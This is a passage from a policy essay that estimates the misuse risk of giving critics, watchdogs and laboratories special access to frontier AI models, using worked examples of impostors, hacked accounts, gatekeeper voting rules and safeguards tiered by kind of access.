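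Later estimates of how far open models lag vary. Anthropic's researchers wrote in September that GLM-5.3 gave open models strong exploit-building ability about five months after Mythos Preview. In those five months, members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, although finding a flaw doesn't mean that every user has installed the fix. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic's account suggests, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several cyber tests. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

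Another test found only a small difference. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* ("DeepSeek has matched OpenAI's closed model on some network-hacking tasks") summarises tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. This is a second-hand report of one company's test, so it is only weak evidence against the institutes' findings.

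The best closed models have kept improving, too. In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that the two models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network's designers had not planted a way in. The two newer models may therefore be much more useful to a thief than an open model is, even if open models catch up within months.

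### Estimating the added risk

A rough estimate of the misuse that a scheme adds multiplies five things:

**added risk = N × p × U × T × (1 − m)**

N is the number of recipients, and p is the chance that one of them is hostile or loses control of the account. U is the harm such an account does in a month beyond what the same person could do with public tools. T is the number of months until open-weight models catch up, and m is the share of the harm that monitoring prevents.

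If any one of the first four is close to zero, the whole risk is small. A higher usage cap has a very low U, so thousands of people can have one safely. A model that writes new exploits has a high U, at least until an open model can do the same.

U is also the hardest to measure, as AISI's December test shows. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that the test didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A median break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, so price wouldn't deter many thieves. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the uplift a stolen account would give.

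The number of accounts that would end up in the wrong hands is easier to estimate. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for access and 200 of them (2%) are hostile. Checks stop 90% of the hostile applicants and wrongly reject 10% of the honest ones, so the scheme admits 20 hostile applicants and 8,820 honest ones. If hackers take over 1% of the honest users' accounts in a year, about 88 more accounts end up in the wrong hands, over four times the number given to hostile applicants.

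All these numbers are assumptions, so it helps to change them one or two at a time.

| Change to the example | Impostors admitted | Honest accounts hacked in a year | Honest applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 88 | 980 |
| Checks stop only half of the impostors | 100 | 88 | 980 |
| 10% of applicants are hostile | 100 | 81 | 900 |
| Stricter checks stop 95% of impostors but reject 20% of honest applicants | 10 | 78 | 1,960 |
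| Security keys cut hacking to 0.2% a year | 20 | 18 | 980 |
| Hackers take over 5% of honest accounts | 20 | 441 | 980 |

Checks could plausibly stop only half of the impostors, given how often organisations skipped proper identity checks in experiments. But where the checks do work, making them stricter is a poor choice, because it prevents about 20 bad accounts and turns away another 980 honest people. Security keys prevent about 70 bad accounts and turn nobody away. In the original example, hacked accounts outnumber impostors whenever hackers take over more than about 0.23% of accounts a year.

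Counting accounts exaggerates the difference, though, because an impostor has access from the first day and a hacker gets it later. If open-weight models catch up after six months, the 20 impostors would have 120 months of use in total. Hackers would take over about 44 accounts during that time and hold each for three months on average, for a total of 132 months, so the two dangers would be about equal. If the provider notices each stolen account within two weeks, the hackers' total falls to 22 months, and the impostors become the larger problem.

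The six-month figure also holds only if recipients keep the same model. If a programme moves them to each new model, open models never catch up, and the risk lasts as long as the programme does. A developer could avoid this by relaxing refusals only on older models that open-weight ones have nearly matched. A laboratory would get less help, but still more than from a model it could run on a laptop, and a thief would gain very little.

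### A scheme of 300 institutions

Suppose the scheme admits only 300 institutions, with one account each and the same error rates. It would contain less than one impostor on average, and hackers would take over about three accounts a year. The larger scheme would have roughly 30 times as many bad accounts. But if the 300 institutions got an exploit-writing model and the thousands in the larger scheme got only a higher usage cap, each bad account in the small scheme would probably do over 30 times as much harm, making the small scheme more dangerous overall.

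With an expected three hacked accounts a year, the chance of at least one is about 95%, so the operator should plan for a break-in from the start. Watchdogs are frequent targets, so a 5% rate may be more realistic, which would mean about 15 hacked accounts a year. If each institution gave accounts to ten employees, about 150 would be hacked each year at that rate, more than the total number of bad accounts in the original scheme of thousands. Limiting the number of named users therefore matters as much as limiting the number of institutions.

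For comparison, if each of the 2,000 organisations and workspaces in OpenAI's cyber programme had one account and hackers took over 1% of these a year, they would take over 20 accounts. Adding 300 watchdogs with one account each, at the 5% rate, would add 15. This increase is substantial but doesn't justify excluding every watchdog. A developer could reasonably demand security keys and a small number of users in return for access.

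Perhaps only 30 of the 300 would be laboratories with a use for exploits. At the 5% rate, those 30 would lose one or two accounts a year.

### How gatekeepers shut out critics

A gatekeeper's overall approval rate is a poor test of its fairness. Suppose 60 of 300 honest applicants have criticised the gatekeeper, and it rejects half of those 60 and accepts everyone else. It can truthfully announce that it approved 90% of honest applicants, although it has removed half of the people most likely to investigate it. The public needs to know who applied and why the gatekeeper rejected some of them, although some applicants will have good reasons to stay anonymous.

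Using several gatekeepers could help. In another invented example, each of three gatekeepers independently rejects a critic half the time and admits an impostor 10% of the time. The results depend on how many have to agree.

| Rule | Critics shut out | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper decides | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three may admit | 12.5% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 50% | 2.8% |

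If any one of the three gatekeepers can admit an applicant, a critic is shut out only when all three refuse, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the time. But an impostor also gets three chances to be admitted. Requiring two approvals keeps out nearly all impostors, but a critic still has a 50% chance of being rejected, the same as with one gatekeeper. Requiring two approvals would help critics if the gatekeepers were fairer. If each rejected a critic 30% of the time, at least two of the three would do so about 22% of the time.

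Suppose 60 critics and eight impostors apply. If any of three gatekeepers could admit applicants, instead of only one, about 22 more critics and between one and two more impostors would get in, or roughly 16 extra critics for each extra impostor. Making that change is an easy decision when the access granted is a higher usage cap, a hard one when it is a model that writes exploits, and would be foolish when it is a model that can help with dangerous biology.

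A better rule would check whether applicants are who they claim to be separately from whether they deserve a place, instead of combining both questions in a single vote. Two of the three gatekeepers would have to confirm an applicant's identity, after which any one of them could admit the applicant. If each gatekeeper wrongly doubts a genuine critic's identity 5% of the time, the scheme would shut out about 13% of critics and admit at most 2.8% of impostors, almost the best result in each column. A gatekeeper could still fake doubts about a critic's identity, but an appeal panel can check a passport or telephone a newsroom much more easily than it can judge whether someone deserves access.

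### When one government can press all three

These calculations assume that each gatekeeper decides independently. If they share a weakness, having three helps much less. Suppose that in 30% of cases a government presses all three to reject a critic and they always give in, while in the rest they decide as before. Even if one approval is enough for access, critics are shut out about 39% of the time instead of 12.5%. Two more gatekeepers would reduce this only to about 32%, and adding more could never bring it below 30%.

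The government may not need to press gatekeepers openly, because those in one country may depend on the same ministry for contracts or permits, and each can guess which applicants the ministry dislikes. Similarly, if all three gatekeepers rely on the same outside company to check documents, an impostor whose forgery fools that company gets past all of them, and requiring two to agree no longer brings the error rate below 10%.

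Gatekeepers in different countries, with different funders, would be harder to pressure all at once. But they would all still depend on the developer to supply the model, so three independent gatekeepers could not have reversed the June order against Anthropic. An institution that can't risk being cut off needs a second developer under another government, or its own copy of an open-weight model. Either backup may be weaker, but it would still work if an order cut off access to the first model.

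### Matching safeguards to the kind of access

The kinds of access carry such different risks that a single entry rule would be too strict for some and too loose for others. These safeguards would suit each kind better.

| Kind of access | Who should qualify | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Higher usage limits | Anyone who passes a status test or a function test, including freelancers | Automated misuse checks and the model's usual refusals |
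| Early access | Institutions that an independent intermediary picks for reserved places | Named users, with the same start date as business partners |
| Less logging | Institutions with confidential sources or clients | Usual refusals, and a log that the recipient keeps |
| Fewer refusals on cyber work | Laboratories with a public record of reporting flaws | Supervised sessions on an isolated machine |
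| Tests involving dangerous biology | Very few specialists | The specialist reports the result and keeps the instructions secret |
| Company records and staff | Courts, legislatures and evaluators that the company didn't choose | Narrow redactions that an outsider can review |
| Copies of closed weights | None of these institutions by default | Inspection on a secure machine |

In a supervised session, an intermediary's employee opens the model for a set period and the laboratory directs the work. The employee checks any exploit code before it leaves the machine. If a laboratory needs this for 20 days a year, a thief has 20 days to misuse the access instead of 365, about 95% fewer, and would also have to fool the employee in the room.

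However, sessions need staff to supervise them. Thirty laboratories using 20 days each would need 600 days of supervision, or about three full-time employees, which an intermediary could manage. If all 300 institutions needed the same, it would take about 27 employees, and there would probably be a long queue. That is another reason to reserve sessions for the few truly dangerous capabilities.

Every tier needs published criteria, written reasons for refusals and an appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. These take few resources compared with supervision. Kembery and Reed suggest that developers make a table matching each style of access with each group of users. They also suggest that developers publish, with each decision, the circumstances that would change it, which would let a rejected newsroom see what to fix.

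Appeals can also correct mistakes that never become public. In the first invented example, the scheme rejected 980 honest people. If half of them appealed and the panel admitted 80% of those, 392 would get in. If half of the 180 rejected impostors also appealed and the panel wrongly admitted 5% of those, four or five impostors would get in too. A developer could accept that for most tiers and use a stricter panel for exploits.

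### Objections that survive

Higher usage limits, confidentiality and company records would give a thief little power to attack anyone, so the fear that journalists and civil-society groups would leak dangerous capabilities isn't a good reason to deny them these kinds of access. The concern still applies to models that can write exploits, because even a small access scheme will probably have an account stolen.

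Average harm is also a bad guide where a single misuse could kill very many people. Ten stolen accounts that each cause minor damage may be tolerable, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic is not, even if the calculated average harm is similar. A gatekeeper also can't assume that a biological capability will soon be public anyway, because the lag of a few months in cybersecurity doesn't apply to biology. Refusing nearly everyone is reasonable for biological capabilities, provided that the few who get access include someone whom neither the developer nor the government picked.

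Supporters of open-weight models are right that owning a copy protects an institution better than any panel or contract can. Their case is weakest for the hardest exploit work, where open models have trailed by a wide margin, and for internal records, which nobody can download. While open models are only slightly behind restricted ones, a thief gains little by stealing a restricted model, and a laboratory wrongly refused access loses little by using an open one. If the gap grows, it becomes more dangerous to admit the wrong applicant and to let a developer or government decide which critics to leave out.
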